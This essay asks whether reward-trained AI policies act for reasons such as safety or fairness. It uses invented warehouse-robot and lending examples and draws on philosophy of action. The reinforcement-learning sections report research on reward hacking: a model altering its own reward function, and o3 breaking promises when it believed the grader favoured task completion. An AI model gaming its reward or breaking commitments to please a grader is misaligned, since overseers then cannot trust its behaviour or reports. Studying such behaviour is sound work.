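# Whether reward-trained policies can act for considerations they do not represent

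## The question, with two examples

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system improves by trial and error. The system acts, a training process scores the result with a number called the reward, and the process then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and since 2019 language models too. They often choose the reward to promote something that matters to people, such as a machine not hurting anyone or a bank treating its applicants equally. If training goes well, the system behaves safely or fairly. It is harder to say whether it behaves that way *for the sake of* safety or fairness, because nothing inside a trained system has to represent either.

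### Training by reward

Training adjusts the policy, the rule the system uses to pick an action based on what it observes. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose weights (adjustable numbers) determine how likely each action is in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the idea with a thermostat that observes the room temperature, switches a heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it flips the switch at random. After many rounds it may settle on a simple rule of turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. That rule refers to the temperature and the switch but not to the reward.

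One widely used family of training methods, the policy-gradient methods, changes the weights by a rule that fits on a line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for the weights, and π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The gradient term is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. Ψ is a score, for instance the total reward that followed the action minus the average for that situation. A positive score makes the action more likely in similar situations, a negative score makes it less likely, and a bigger score means a bigger change. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise describes actions that lead to high returns as gaining probability and actions that lead to low returns as losing it.

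As a toy example of the rule, suppose a single weight sets the log-odds that a robot slows down in some situation, and the robot currently slows there 30% of the time. On one trial it slows and gets a reward of +2. With a step size of 0.5, the update adds 0.5 × 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7 to the weight, and from then on the robot slows in that situation about 46% of the time. The reward's only lasting effect is this slight increase in the weight. The reward scales the update but is not an input to the policy. A designer could include it as an extra observation, but the method does not require this, and after training there is often no reward to include.

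### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

Textbooks commonly describe a reinforcement learner as an agent that tries to maximise its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this confuses what training does with what the trained policy aims for. Turner's example is a robot that puts away trash while a person presses a reward button at each success. Just before a press, the network was presumably running something like a trash detector connected to a grabbing routine, so the update strengthens that. The update works just as well if the network doesn't represent the button. Turner adds that if the training room is blue, nobody expects the robot to care about blue walls, and that there is no better reason to expect it to care about reward.

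Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce policies that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes with it. If the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for heading towards red objects. Turner has since narrowed the claim in two ways. In the original post, Turner claimed that reward strengthens whichever computations came before it, but later withdrew this as a general truth about policy-gradient methods and now holds only that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. A 2023 note also limits the post to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world.

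Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was unpersuaded. He replied beneath the post that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outscore a policy of trying to do the task, so training will tend to find it. Steven Byrnes answered that early in training, doing the task and getting reward go together almost perfectly, so the system may settle on the task before any difference shows up. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection from the writer gwern, that reward is the target after all for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Christiano's and Turner's claims are partly compatible. Turner is right that the update does not require a policy to contain any representation of reward. Christiano is predicting which policies win out in the long run, and that depends on the system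 and how it starts.

Language models have already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. According to Lambert, developers first train a network to predict text, then use worked examples to train it to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning then takes two main forms. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer, and its score serves as the reward. In the second, the reward comes from an automated check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In both forms, the "action" is usually a whole response, which gets one number. When the reward comes from people's preferences, developers commonly add a penalty to keep the policy from drifting too far from where it began.

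By then the network has been trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training. Turner concedes that this matters in a later post, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. One of Turner's original arguments was that a system early in training could not yet have thoughts about reward for the process to strengthen, and Turner no longer endorses it for language models. Turner still thinks the main prediction holds, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the post thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 do aim at reward in a weak sense, since they seem intent on "solving the task" even by means nobody intended.

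Better evidence now comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their environments score them as capability training went on, and the paper tested whether this reasoning affects their behaviour. The researchers took snapshots of o3 from a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automatic process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. With a late snapshot, the copy whose documents had the grader favouring completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an earlier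 snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the copies grew from 16 points to 78, which is hard to explain unless something in the late model carries information about what the grader favours and that information influences the model's choice.

So a policy can come to represent reward, although the training method does not make it do so. The two sides also define reward-seeking differently. Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choices: it reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. He allows that such a system might contain no representation of reward at all. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by what produces the choices, and call a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader, the reward or the oversight process and that representation guides what it does. The same distinction applies to the question about safety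 and fairness.

### A warehouse robot

Reward enters every training update, but the finished policy need not represent it. Safety influences the policy less directly, only through somebody's choice of reward. Højmark and colleagues recall two known cases in which a system learned a proxy, a feature that went together with the intended one during training. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. A program for spotting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

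A made-up case allows cleaner comparisons. A delivery robot crosses a warehouse floor. In training, it loses 10 points whenever it passes near a person at full speed and 1 point whenever it slows down, because slowing down takes time. Yellow tape marks the busy walkways, so tape and people mostly appear together across 1,000 crossings.

| | Yellow tape | No tape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person ahead | 190 | 10 | 200 |
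| Nobody ahead | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Training might have produced any of three policies. Robot A slows when its camera picks up yellow tape, which gives it a hit rate of 95% (190 of the 200 crossings with a person ahead) and a false-alarm rate of 5% (40 of the 800 empty ones). Robot B has a part of its network that works as a person detector, and it slows when the detector fires, whether or not there is tape. The detector has the same hit and false-alarm rates as A. Robot C forecasts where it and everything moving nearby will be in a few seconds if it keeps its speed. When the forecast contains a collision, C checks whether a lower speed would prevent it, and slows down if so. C's forecasts happen to have the same rates too.

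Each robot slows 230 times and speeds past a person 10 times, for a loss of 230 + 100 = 330 points. (A robot that never slowed would lose 2,000, and one that always slowed would lose 1,000.) Since the robots earn the same total reward, that total gives no reason to prefer one robot's policy to another's. Which policy a real training run would reach depends on other factors, most importantly what the network could already detect when training began.

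The robots stop behaving alike when the warehouse changes. If someone pulls up the tape, A drives toward people at full speed, while B and C still slow down. If someone stands behind a glass wall, B slows down but C does not, because it predicts no collision.

### A lender

The second example is also invented. A bank trains a policy to approve or refuse loans based on income, debts and postcode. The policy never receives the applicant's ethnic group, but the training process has access to it. After each batch of decisions, the training process subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the gap between two groups' approval rates.

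Suppose the groups have the same incomes and debts, but 70% of one group and 20% of the other live in certain postcodes. At first, the policy lowers the chance of approval by 40 percentage points for anyone who lives there, so the gap in approval rates is 40 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 20 points. Batches with a smaller gap score better, so training shrinks the weight on postcode until the reduction is 4 points. The gap is then 4 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 2 points.

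When the trained lending model processes an application, it adds up income, debts and a postcode term that now has little effect. No step in that sum concerns groups, approval rates or equal treatment. The penalty explains why the postcode term is so small, but a fact can explain what a system does without being the system's reason for doing it.

### Whether these systems act for safety or fairness

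Do any of the robots slow down for the sake of safety, and does the lender make its decisions for the sake of fairness? Provisional definitions of three terms help clarify the question. A *consideration* is a fact that counts for or against an action, such as that a person is in the way or that a decision would be unfair. A system *tracks* a consideration if its behaviour varies reliably with whether the consideration is present, whatever internal process causes this. It *represents* the consideration if it has an internal state that stands for it, that can be wrong about it, and that the system uses in producing its behaviour. Philosophers disagree a good deal about what makes a state stand for one thing rather than another.

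All three robots track the presence of people, at least on this floor and with this tape, but their inner states can be wrong about different things. When A slows on an empty stretch of taped floor, its tape-sensing state is correct, because the tape is there. When B slows for a coat on a stand, its detector has misidentified the coat as a person. C can also incorrectly predict a collision that would never have happened.

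The lender is a stranger case than Robot A, because its weights are now fixed. If people move house, or if income comes to differ between the groups, the gap could return and the lender would not adjust. Training tracked the gap in each batch, but the finished lender just has a small postcode weight that suits the population it trained on. Its decisions are fair for that population, although it does not track fairness, let alone represent it.

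Most people would probably say that A does not slow for anyone's safety and that C does, if any of them do. The representation argument would explain both verdicts. According to this argument, acting for a consideration means being guided by it, such guidance requires something inside the system that stands in for the consideration, and such a stand-in is a representation. If the argument is sound, neither A nor the lender acts for the relevant consideration, however well they behave. B is harder to classify. It has a state that stands for people and can be wrong about them, but it has none for harm. It is unclear whether slowing because a person is in the way already counts as slowing for safety, or whether the robot would also need some grasp of what the slowing is meant to prevent.

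## Acting for a reason

Whether any of the three robots slows down for the sake of safety depends on what counts as acting for a reason. Philosophers have mostly studied this with people in mind, and their distinctions are easiest to see in human cases.

### Three kinds of reason

Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, describes Erin, who leaves a meeting because she mistakenly thinks it is over. We can add to this story a fire downstairs that nobody in the room knows about. Three things could then be called "the reason" Erin left.

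The fire is a *normative reason* for Erin to leave, because it counts in favour of leaving whether or not she knows about it. Her *motivating reason* is that the meeting is over. This is the consideration in light of which she leaves, and the one she would give if asked why, though it is false. Her *belief* that the meeting is over is an *explanatory reason*. It explains why she left, but she wasn't thinking about her own beliefs and didn't take them to favour leaving. Some philosophers, including Hieronymi, use "motivating reason" for psychological facts like this one. This report follows the more common usage, which matches the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016).

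One fact can play all three roles. In an example from Alvarez's *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality* (2016), Ada goes into college on a Saturday because there is an important lecture. The lecture favours going, Ada goes in light of it, and it explains why she went. Things without motives still have explanatory reasons. Hieronymi mentions an engine that fails because of extreme heat, and nobody thinks the heat counts in favour of failing. The fairness penalty is likewise an explanatory reason for the lender's small postcode weight.

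### Doing the right thing for another reason

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. If he does so only because a reputation for honesty is good for trade, he does what is fair, but not because it is fair. His receipts would be the same with either motive. To tell the motives apart, one would have to see how he treats a customer he could safely cheat, such as a traveller who will never come back, just as the tape had to be removed to tell Robot A from Robot B.

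The experiment on o3 by Højmark and colleagues included such a comparison. The late copy that had learned of a grader favouring honesty usually kept its promise, while its counterpart usually broke the same promise. Without the counterpart's results, the first copy would have seemed fairly honest.

A person who responds to the right fact can also act for that reason in one sense but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Julia Markovits's example in which you run into a burning house because you can help a child escape, but only because you expect praise and a reward. You are responding to the child's danger, but you would not care about it if nobody were going to thank you. Some philosophers think you lack a desire to save the child for the child's own sake. Others think you lack a kind of knowledge, either that the danger is a reason or of how to treat it as one.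 On either view, Robot B's person detector might be enough for it to slow because a person is in the way, but not for it to slow for the sake of safety.

### Reasons as causes

Suppose the shopkeeper wants both to be fair and to get more trade, and knows that honest prices serve both ends. Donald Davidson held in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the reason for which the shopkeeper charges honestly is the one that causes him to do so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson thought only causation could distinguish the reason someone acted on from the other reasons they had.

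Many philosophers of Davidson's time thought that reasons could not be causes. Their main argument was that causal claims rest on general laws and repeated observation, whereas we usually know why someone acted without either. Davidson agreed that explaining an action by its reasons needs no laws, but insisted that it still involves a cause, which he called a *primary reason*. On his view, as Speaks (2004) sets it out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a primary reason causes the action and consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with some property, such as wanting to do what brings in trade, and a belief that this action has the property.

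Causation is not enough for acting for a reason, as Davidson himself showed with a counterexample in 1973. In Bill Brewer's version, an exhausted climber is holding her partner on a rope and desperately wants to be rid of his weight. She suddenly realises that she could let go, and the thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her desire and belief favoured letting go, and together they caused her hand to open, but she did not drop him intentionally or for that reason. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

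Machines could have deviant causal chains too. Imagine a robot whose person detector draws so much current when it fires that the wheels lose power. A state that stands for a person makes the robot slow down, but only through a wiring fault, so it seems wrong to say that the person's presence guides the robot. But if the robot is trained with rewards, slowing near people scores well, so training could come to rely on the fault and make the detector fire earlier. The faulty route would then persist because it prevents accidents, and it would no longer be obvious that the chain is deviant.

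Davidson required the cause to produce the action "in the right way". According to Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, he considered any attempt to specify the right way hopeless and even harmful. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson admitted that his 1973 essay contradicted an optimistic footnote in his 1963 article about stating sufficient conditions for intentional action. Others have kept trying, and Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, suggests that a causal chain is of the right kind if every link is the exercise of a disposition that makes rational sense of the next step. The climber's nerves would fail that test. No proposal has won general agreement, so any theory that relies on guidance uses a concept that nobody has fully defined.

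### Mental states or facts

For Davidson, the reasons for which people act are mental states. This view, *psychologism*, was standard until around the end of the twentieth century. According to its main rival, *factualism*, reasons are facts, and few of them are facts about anyone's mind. Alvarez, who defends factualism, points out that people deciding what to do seldom reason from premises about their own beliefs. An exception is someone who believes that light bulbs are spying on them, who might take the fact that they believe this as a reason to see a psychiatrist. But Ada reasons from the lecture, not from her belief in it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy makes the related argument that a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could also favour the action, since otherwise nobody could ever act for a good reason. The fact that there is a lecture favours Ada's trip. If her motivating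 reason were a mental state, it could not be that fact.

Factualists have more difficulty with mistakes. Erin seems to act on the fact that the meeting is over, but it isn't over. Alvarez concludes that Erin has only an *apparent reason*, something she treats as a reason but which isn't one, just as a forged Chagall is not a Chagall. The psychological fact that she believed the meeting was over explains why she left. Dancy also rejects psychologism, but allows that a falsehood can be someone's motivating reason.

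| | Erin's motivating reason if the meeting is over | Her motivating reason if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Her belief that it is over, with a wish to leave when it ends | The same belief and wish |
| Alvarez | The fact that it is over | None, only an apparent reason |
| Dancy | That it is over | That it is over, although this is false |

In 2000 Dancy claimed that a falsehood can explain an action, which most philosophers find unacceptable. Alvarez reports that he had changed his mind by 2014. On his later view, the explanation of Erin's departure is that she left *for the reason that* the meeting was over, which can be true even though the meeting was still going on. Alvarez finds this hardly less paradoxical. In *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, Singh objects to factualism with the case of two people who have exactly the same experiences and reasoning,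 although a demon is deceiving one of them. Singh argues that their motivating reasons are surely the same, but factualists have to say that they differ. Alvarez can still say that both people act equally rationally, because on her view acting on an apparent reason can be as rational as acting on a real one.

Which side is right makes little difference for trained policies. The same detector is active when Robot B slows for the coat on a stand as when it slows for a person, whether we call the detector's state its reason, call the coat an apparent reason, or deny that robots have reasons. More importantly, the two sides mostly agree that nobody can act for a reason without believing it, knowing it or standing in some similar relation to it. Alvarez thinks this is undeniable. Davidson counts the mental state as part of the reason, while Dancy considers it an "enabling condition", something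 that has to be in place before the reason can explain anything.

### The representation argument

The representation argument builds on that agreement. It has three premises:

1. An agent acts for a consideration only if the consideration guides it.
2. A consideration guides an agent only if something in the agent stands for the consideration and helps produce the act.
3. Whatever stands for a consideration in this way represents it.

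It follows that an agent acts only for considerations that it represents. Anyone who thinks Robot A slows for people's safety therefore has to reject a premise or find a representation of safety in A.

Cases like the shopkeeper's support premise 1. He does what fairness favours, but we still deny that he acts for it, apparently because it doesn't guide him. The objections to this premise come from agents who seem to act for a consideration that is not guiding them at the time, for instance because it had its effect earlier, in their training. Philosophers also disagree about what guidance requires. Several, including John Hyman, think that a fact guides only those who know it. On this view, if you leave for an appointment after glancing at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, the fact that it is five o'clock did not guide you. Dustin Locke disagrees. He thinks that if a driver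 in a region full of fake barns heads for the one real barn without knowing that it is real, the fact that it is a barn can still guide him. The representation argument doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because guidance would still require a representation even if Hyman is right that it requires more.

The best support for premise 2 comes from cases of mistake. Erin left the room thinking the meeting had ended, but it had not. Its ending therefore cannot have made her leave, so something about her must have. If the meeting really had ended, her thoughts might have been the same, and it is natural to infer that the same state would have made her leave. Hieronymi notes the uncomfortable consequence that even when Erin is right, the actual end of the meeting begins to look unnecessary for explaining why she leaves.

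Critics of premise 2 can reject the inference from the mistaken case to the successful one. Leiter Reports (2011), a philosophy blog, attributes to Elizabeth Anscombe the view that to act is to exercise a power to move one's body intentionally, not to have beliefs and desires that cause one's body to move. Her work is the basis of the most important rival to causal theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who takes this view could treat Erin's mistake as a failed exercise of an ability to respond to how things are, so the failure would need a special explanation that the success does not. A more modest objection is that even if Erin must believe that the meeting is over, her belief might be a pattern in her behavior as a whole rather than an identifiable part of her. That possibility matters for neural networks because researchers look for representations in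 particular patterns of internal activity. Other critics point to systems that seem to respond to a consideration without containing anything that represents it.

Mistakes support premise 3 as well. Erin's belief is wrong about the meeting, and Robot B's detector is wrong about the coat. The capacity to be wrong about something is a common sign of representing it. The objection is that many internal states vary with something outside and cause behaviour without clearly representing anything. For example, the metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat bends as the room warms until it opens a switch, and philosophers disagree about whether the strip represents the temperature.

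Premises 2 and 3 both use the phrase "stands for", and their plausibility depends on what it means. If a state stands for whatever it reliably varies with, premise 2 is fairly easy to accept, but the thermostat makes premise 3 doubtful. If standing for something requires the ability to be wrong about it, premise 3 is nearly true by definition, and the argument depends on whether premise 2 is true. The argument would be invalid if it used the weak sense in one premise and the strong sense in the other.

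On Singh's even stricter account, someone acts for a reason only if she represents it *as* a normative reason and this representation explains her act in the right way. That would probably rule out even Robot C, which forecasts collisions but has no state that represents one thing as counting in favour of another. Regress arguments and discussions of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who does the right thing while believing it to be wrong, both bear on whether acting for a reason requires this much.

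### Reasons the agent is unaware of

Premise 1 would be doubtful if people could act for considerations that are not guiding them, and the most likely examples are considerations they are unaware of. Wiland (2015) notes in *Reasons for action* that people who act for a reason typically know what it is in a special first-personal way. That claim allows for exceptions, and acting out of habit seems to be one.

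Schlosser compares Sue, who stops at a red light, with Pete, who locks his front door on the way out. Sue notices the light, but Pete may notice nothing that he takes as a reason for turning the key. Schlosser argues that both act for reasons, even if they picked up their habits as children by doing as they were told. Pete acts for a reason provided that he is disposed to give a suitable one when the subject comes up, such as that locking the door keeps burglars out, and that this disposition helps to cause what he does. He therefore need not think about burglars as he locks up, but he does need a standing state that concerns them and affects his behaviour. Suppose he moves to a flat where the door locks itself, learns this, and still turns the key for years. The risk of burglary explains how the habit began, but it is hard to believe that it still guides him. The lending policy is in a similar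 position if the population changes while its postcode weight stays fixed.

Schlosser's condition is awkward to apply to machines. The warehouse robots cannot discuss anything, and language models will generate reasons for almost any action. A model's tendency to mention safety would therefore support the claim that it acted for the sake of safety only if that tendency helped cause the safe behaviour.

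Skilled action raises a different problem. Markovits uses the case of Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner without loss of life after it had lost all engine thrust. He said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the lives at stake, and suggested that doing so would have distracted him. Yet it would be odd to conclude that he didn't act for the sake of the people on board. Asking whether he would have flown differently with no lives at stake is a poor test of this, because a good pilot would fly the same way in a simulator. A better test is whether he would have landed differently if the landing that was best for the aircraft had become dangerous for the passengers. If so, their safety was guiding him even though he wasn't thinking about it. If he would only have carried on with a drilled routine, the people who designed the drill had the passengers in mind, but it is less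 clear that he acted for the same reason.

Unconscious influences differ in kind. In experiments going back to work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in the 1970s, people choosing among identical items tended to pick the one on the right, and then explained the choice by its supposed quality. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* suggests that such influences are explanatory reasons but not motivating ones. This seems correct, since nobody in the experiments took an item's being on the right to count in its favour, even unconsciously.

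Suppose a manager finds fault with every report a rival writes, and sincerely denies that rivalry has anything to do with it. The complaints stop when the rival moves to another department and start again when a new rival arrives. Schlosser's condition would not count rivalry as the manager's reason, because he isn't disposed to offer it as one. But rivalry seems to guide him, whereas position on a table does not guide a shopper, and something in him must be keeping track of who his rivals are. If so, he acts for a reason he is unaware of, and premise 1 survives, because guidance does not require awareness.

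There are also considerations that the agent has no contact with at all. The philosopher Mark Schroeder describes Nate, who loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones. A surprise party is waiting for him at home. That seems to be a reason for him to go home, but he cannot go *for* that reason, because knowing about the party would spoil the surprise. Premises 1 and 2 also imply that he cannot go for that reason.

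The case changes if a friend who knows about the party tells Nate that he has a very good reason to go home, without saying what it is, and he goes. His going now depends on the party, since the friend would not otherwise have spoken, but Nate still does not represent a party. Some philosophers think the party can motivate him indirectly, through the friend's advice. One could equally say that his reason is just that a trustworthy friend told him to go. Robot A is in a similar position, because it slows for tape that marks where people walk. But Nate believes that he has a good reason to go home, whereas Robot A does not represent that there is a good reason to slow down.

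## Reasons behind the training and reasons the policy has

Nothing in Robot A represents a good reason to slow down at the tape, but its builders had one. They took points away for passing close to people because they didn't want anyone to get hurt. Perhaps safety is the robot's reason after all, because without that concern, training would have given it different weights and it would behave differently.

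### Reasons that nobody represents

The same question arises in biology. When an ant dies in the nest, other ants carry the body out. They are reacting to a chemical that dead ants give off, and have no concept of death or hygiene. But removing corpses presumably protects the colony from disease, which would explain why the behaviour evolved. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a reason like this a *free-floating rationale*. It explains why natural selection favoured the behaviour, even though nobody represents it.

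It is not obvious whether the ants *have* this reason. Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, takes Dennett to hold that organisms have reasons for their behaviour even when they cannot represent them. *The New York Review of Books* instead describes Dennett's view as being that even people do most things, such as digesting a meal or moving the right muscles to grasp a doorknob, for reasons that are not their own. Both descriptions fit the facts about ants, but the choice between them matters if someone claims that the ants act *for* hygiene, because the ants would then be a counterexample to the representation argument.

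Dennett sorts minds by how they arrive at their behaviour. Clatterbuck (2018) explains in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* that "Skinnerian" creatures learn by trial and error, "Popperian" creatures test actions in an internal model before taking them, and "Gregorian" creatures can also think about their models. Robot C, which forecasts collisions, resembles a Popperian creature. But Dennett thinks Popperian creatures need not understand the models they use, and that only humans are fully Gregorian.

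Trained policies differ from ants in that somebody did have the reason in mind. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, contrasts free-floating rationales with the reason for a dachshund's short legs, which breeders represented when they chose which dogs to mate. Training by reward falls between these cases. The warehouse engineers represented safety when they chose the penalty, but they didn't choose the solution, and they might be surprised to learn that Robot A relies on tape. Slowing at the tape is a good idea because people walk there, but perhaps nobody ever thought of that as a reason for the robot to slow down.

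Dennett also denies that designers conclusively decide what their products are for. Somebody who sets out to build an alarm clock may end up with a paperweight, and an obsolete mainframe computer can make a good boat anchor. Similarly, he treats designers' opinions about what a robot's internal state is for as useful evidence, but the robot may have changed in response to its environment in ways they didn't foresee. So his view gives little support for inferring a policy's reasons from its designers' purposes.

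### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske gave the history of a system a larger role. His *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004) distinguishes a *triggering cause*, the event that sets off an effect, from a *structuring cause*, which explains why that trigger has that effect. When you move a computer mouse, the movement triggers the cursor's motion, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. When Robot A slows down, tape coming into view is the triggering cause, and the penalties the robot received in training are structuring causes.

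Plenty of structuring causes have nothing to do with reasons. An electrician's work explains why pressing a button rings a doorbell, but the doorbell doesn't ring for the electrician's reasons. Dretske's idea was that learning can produce a special case, in which a system behaves as it does because of what one of its internal states represents. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's three conditions for behaviour that thought governs:

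1. The system has internal states of some type that correlate with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain type of output when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets already has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, they taste good, and a connection forms between the state and pecking, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. The bird now uses the state as an indicator of red pellets, so for Dretske the state represents them. He was even willing to call it a belief that there are red pellets ahead.

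Robot A does quite well by this test. In the training crossings, a person was ahead 190 of the 230 times that the robot detected tape, or 83%. Passing at full speed there would have lost an average of 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 points, against 1 point for slowing down. On untaped floor, a person was ahead only 10 times in 770, so full speed was better, losing an average of 0.13 points. If tape had had no connection with people, the chance of a person being ahead would have been 20% everywhere. Full speed would then have lost 2 points on average, and the best policy would have been to slow down everywhere. The correlation between the tape-sensing state and people therefore helps explain why that state now slows the robot.

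Dretske's conditions seem to allow that Robot A's slowing is a response to people, not just to tape. They don't as easily allow that it is a response to safety, because the penalty for passing near someone was the same whether or not an accident was likely. The connection between tape and danger therefore affected training only through the designers' choice of penalty.

There are two common objections to Dretske's account. Dennett asked in 1991 why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could set up the same one. One could answer that thermostats would then be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, but Butlin considers this answer unsatisfying on its own. The other objection, as *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports, is that Dretske explained why a *type* of mental state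 causes a *type* of movement, when many critics wanted to know what a state's content contributes to a single act. Training may explain why tape makes Robot A slow down in general, but it is less clear that people's presence in training contributes anything when the robot slows down today. The 2003 paper tries to extend Dretske's approach to single acts.

### Butlin's extra condition

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it receives an image and assigns a probability to each category, and its weights are then adjusted to make the correct label more probable. Some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training links this pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three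 conditions. Like a heart, it performs a function, but it has no goals and does not seem to be an agent.

According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks *instrumental behaviour*, which means producing an output because it contributes to doing well over a whole episode of interaction, for example by making a later reward available. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A game-playing program may have to make a move that scores nothing to reach a position from which it can score. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent only if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that takes account of how outputs affect later inputs and promotes some kind of feedback over whole episodes.

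The requirement concerns the learning process, so two systems that behave alike can differ in whether they are agents. Suppose Robot B learned from scores for whole journeys, in which slowing down affects what it meets next. Engineers then record its decisions and train a second network to copy them, correcting it one decision at a time. Butlin would count Robot B as an agent but not the copy, however well the copy drives. He also holds that a trained policy remains an agent after its weights stop changing, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Language models trained only to predict text don't qualify, since their outputs don't affect their inputs during training. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which each step changes what the model sees next, removes that obstacle.

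### The lender

The finished lender does not track fairness, so it is harder to find anything in it that meets Dretske's conditions. The best candidate is its postcode input, which correlates with ethnic group. This correlation helps explain the finished policy, because if equal shares of both groups had lived in the affected postcodes, the postcode term would have created no gap and the penalty would not have changed that term. But the second condition requires the system to learn to *produce* an output when it is in a certain state, and training mostly taught the lender to stop responding to postcodes. Fairness is therefore a structuring cause of the lender's decisions, even though the lender did not learn to detect it.

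The lender also fails Butlin's condition. Its decision about one applicant does not affect who applies next, and training did not reward it for exploiting any such effect. In this it resembles a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, and Butlin says such programs are generally not agents. A lender trained on years of simulated lending, in which a refusal today changes who applies next year, might be an agent.

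Butlin's distinction between functions and goals describes the lender better. A feature's function is to produce the effect that caused learning or selection to keep it. The function of the lender's small postcode weight could therefore be to keep approval rates close together, much as a heart's function is to pump blood. Goals belong to whole systems, and on Butlin's account only agents have them. Part of the lender can therefore literally be *for* fairness, although the lender does nothing for the sake of fairness.

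### Whether the policy inherits the reason

The best case for attributing the training's reason to the policy comes from philosophers who explain reasons by function, whom Butterfill calls Teleologists in *Two kinds of purposive action*. In his example, Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. Sarah likes lilies, and she also appreciates getting flowers of any kind. To decide which of these facts is Ashwin's reason, Mentalists, as Butterfill calls them, look at the content of the mental state on which Ashwin acts, while Teleologists look at the conditions under which this kind of action normally succeeds. On Ruth Millikan's version of the Teleologist view, Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason if earlier gifts of lilies worked because people liked lilies, and if those successes explain why he buys them now.

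Robot A has this kind of history. Slowing at the tape saved points because people were there, and that success explains why the robot does it now. A Teleologist could therefore say that it slows down for people without having any state that stands for them, which would make premise 2 of the representation argument false. Dennett (1993) gives this view some further support in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, arguing that no system, human or otherwise, responds to meanings in the fully principled way that Dretske wanted. Systems only approximate it, some better than others. Even an engineer may adopt a good design merely because it was the one that came to mind. If Dennett is right, Robot A might differ from a careful human driver only in degree.

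But the Teleologist's explanation starts from a purpose, such as Ashwin's intention to cheer Sarah up, and it isn't obvious what Robot A's purpose is. If we use Butlin's account of goals, its purpose is to lose few points over a journey. People then matter to the robot only as a means to that purpose, as honesty matters to Kant's shopkeeper only as a means to trade.

Butterfill thinks that Teleologists and Mentalists are each right about a different kind of action. When a rat presses a lever for sugar water, or a person runs for a bus without thinking about why running would help, there are reasons for which the action occurs, but the agent is not aware of them as reasons. Other actions happen partly because the agent is aware of reasons for them, and Butterfill counts only these as "done for reasons". Part of his evidence is the case of Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger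 although he knows that it won't impress her. The Teleologist holds that an agent's reasons always favour the action, so this view cannot include the consideration that makes Tom's driving irrational by his own standards. Robot A's slowing could at most be an action of the first kind, like the rat's lever-pressing.

The case against crediting the policy with the reasons behind its training starts from the difference between explanatory and motivating reasons. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, points out that a robot's programming and surroundings can explain its behaviour. That doesn't settle whether the robot acts in light of considerations that it takes to favour what it does. The designers' concern for safety explains Robot A's behaviour, but it would take a further argument to show that safety is also the robot's own reason.

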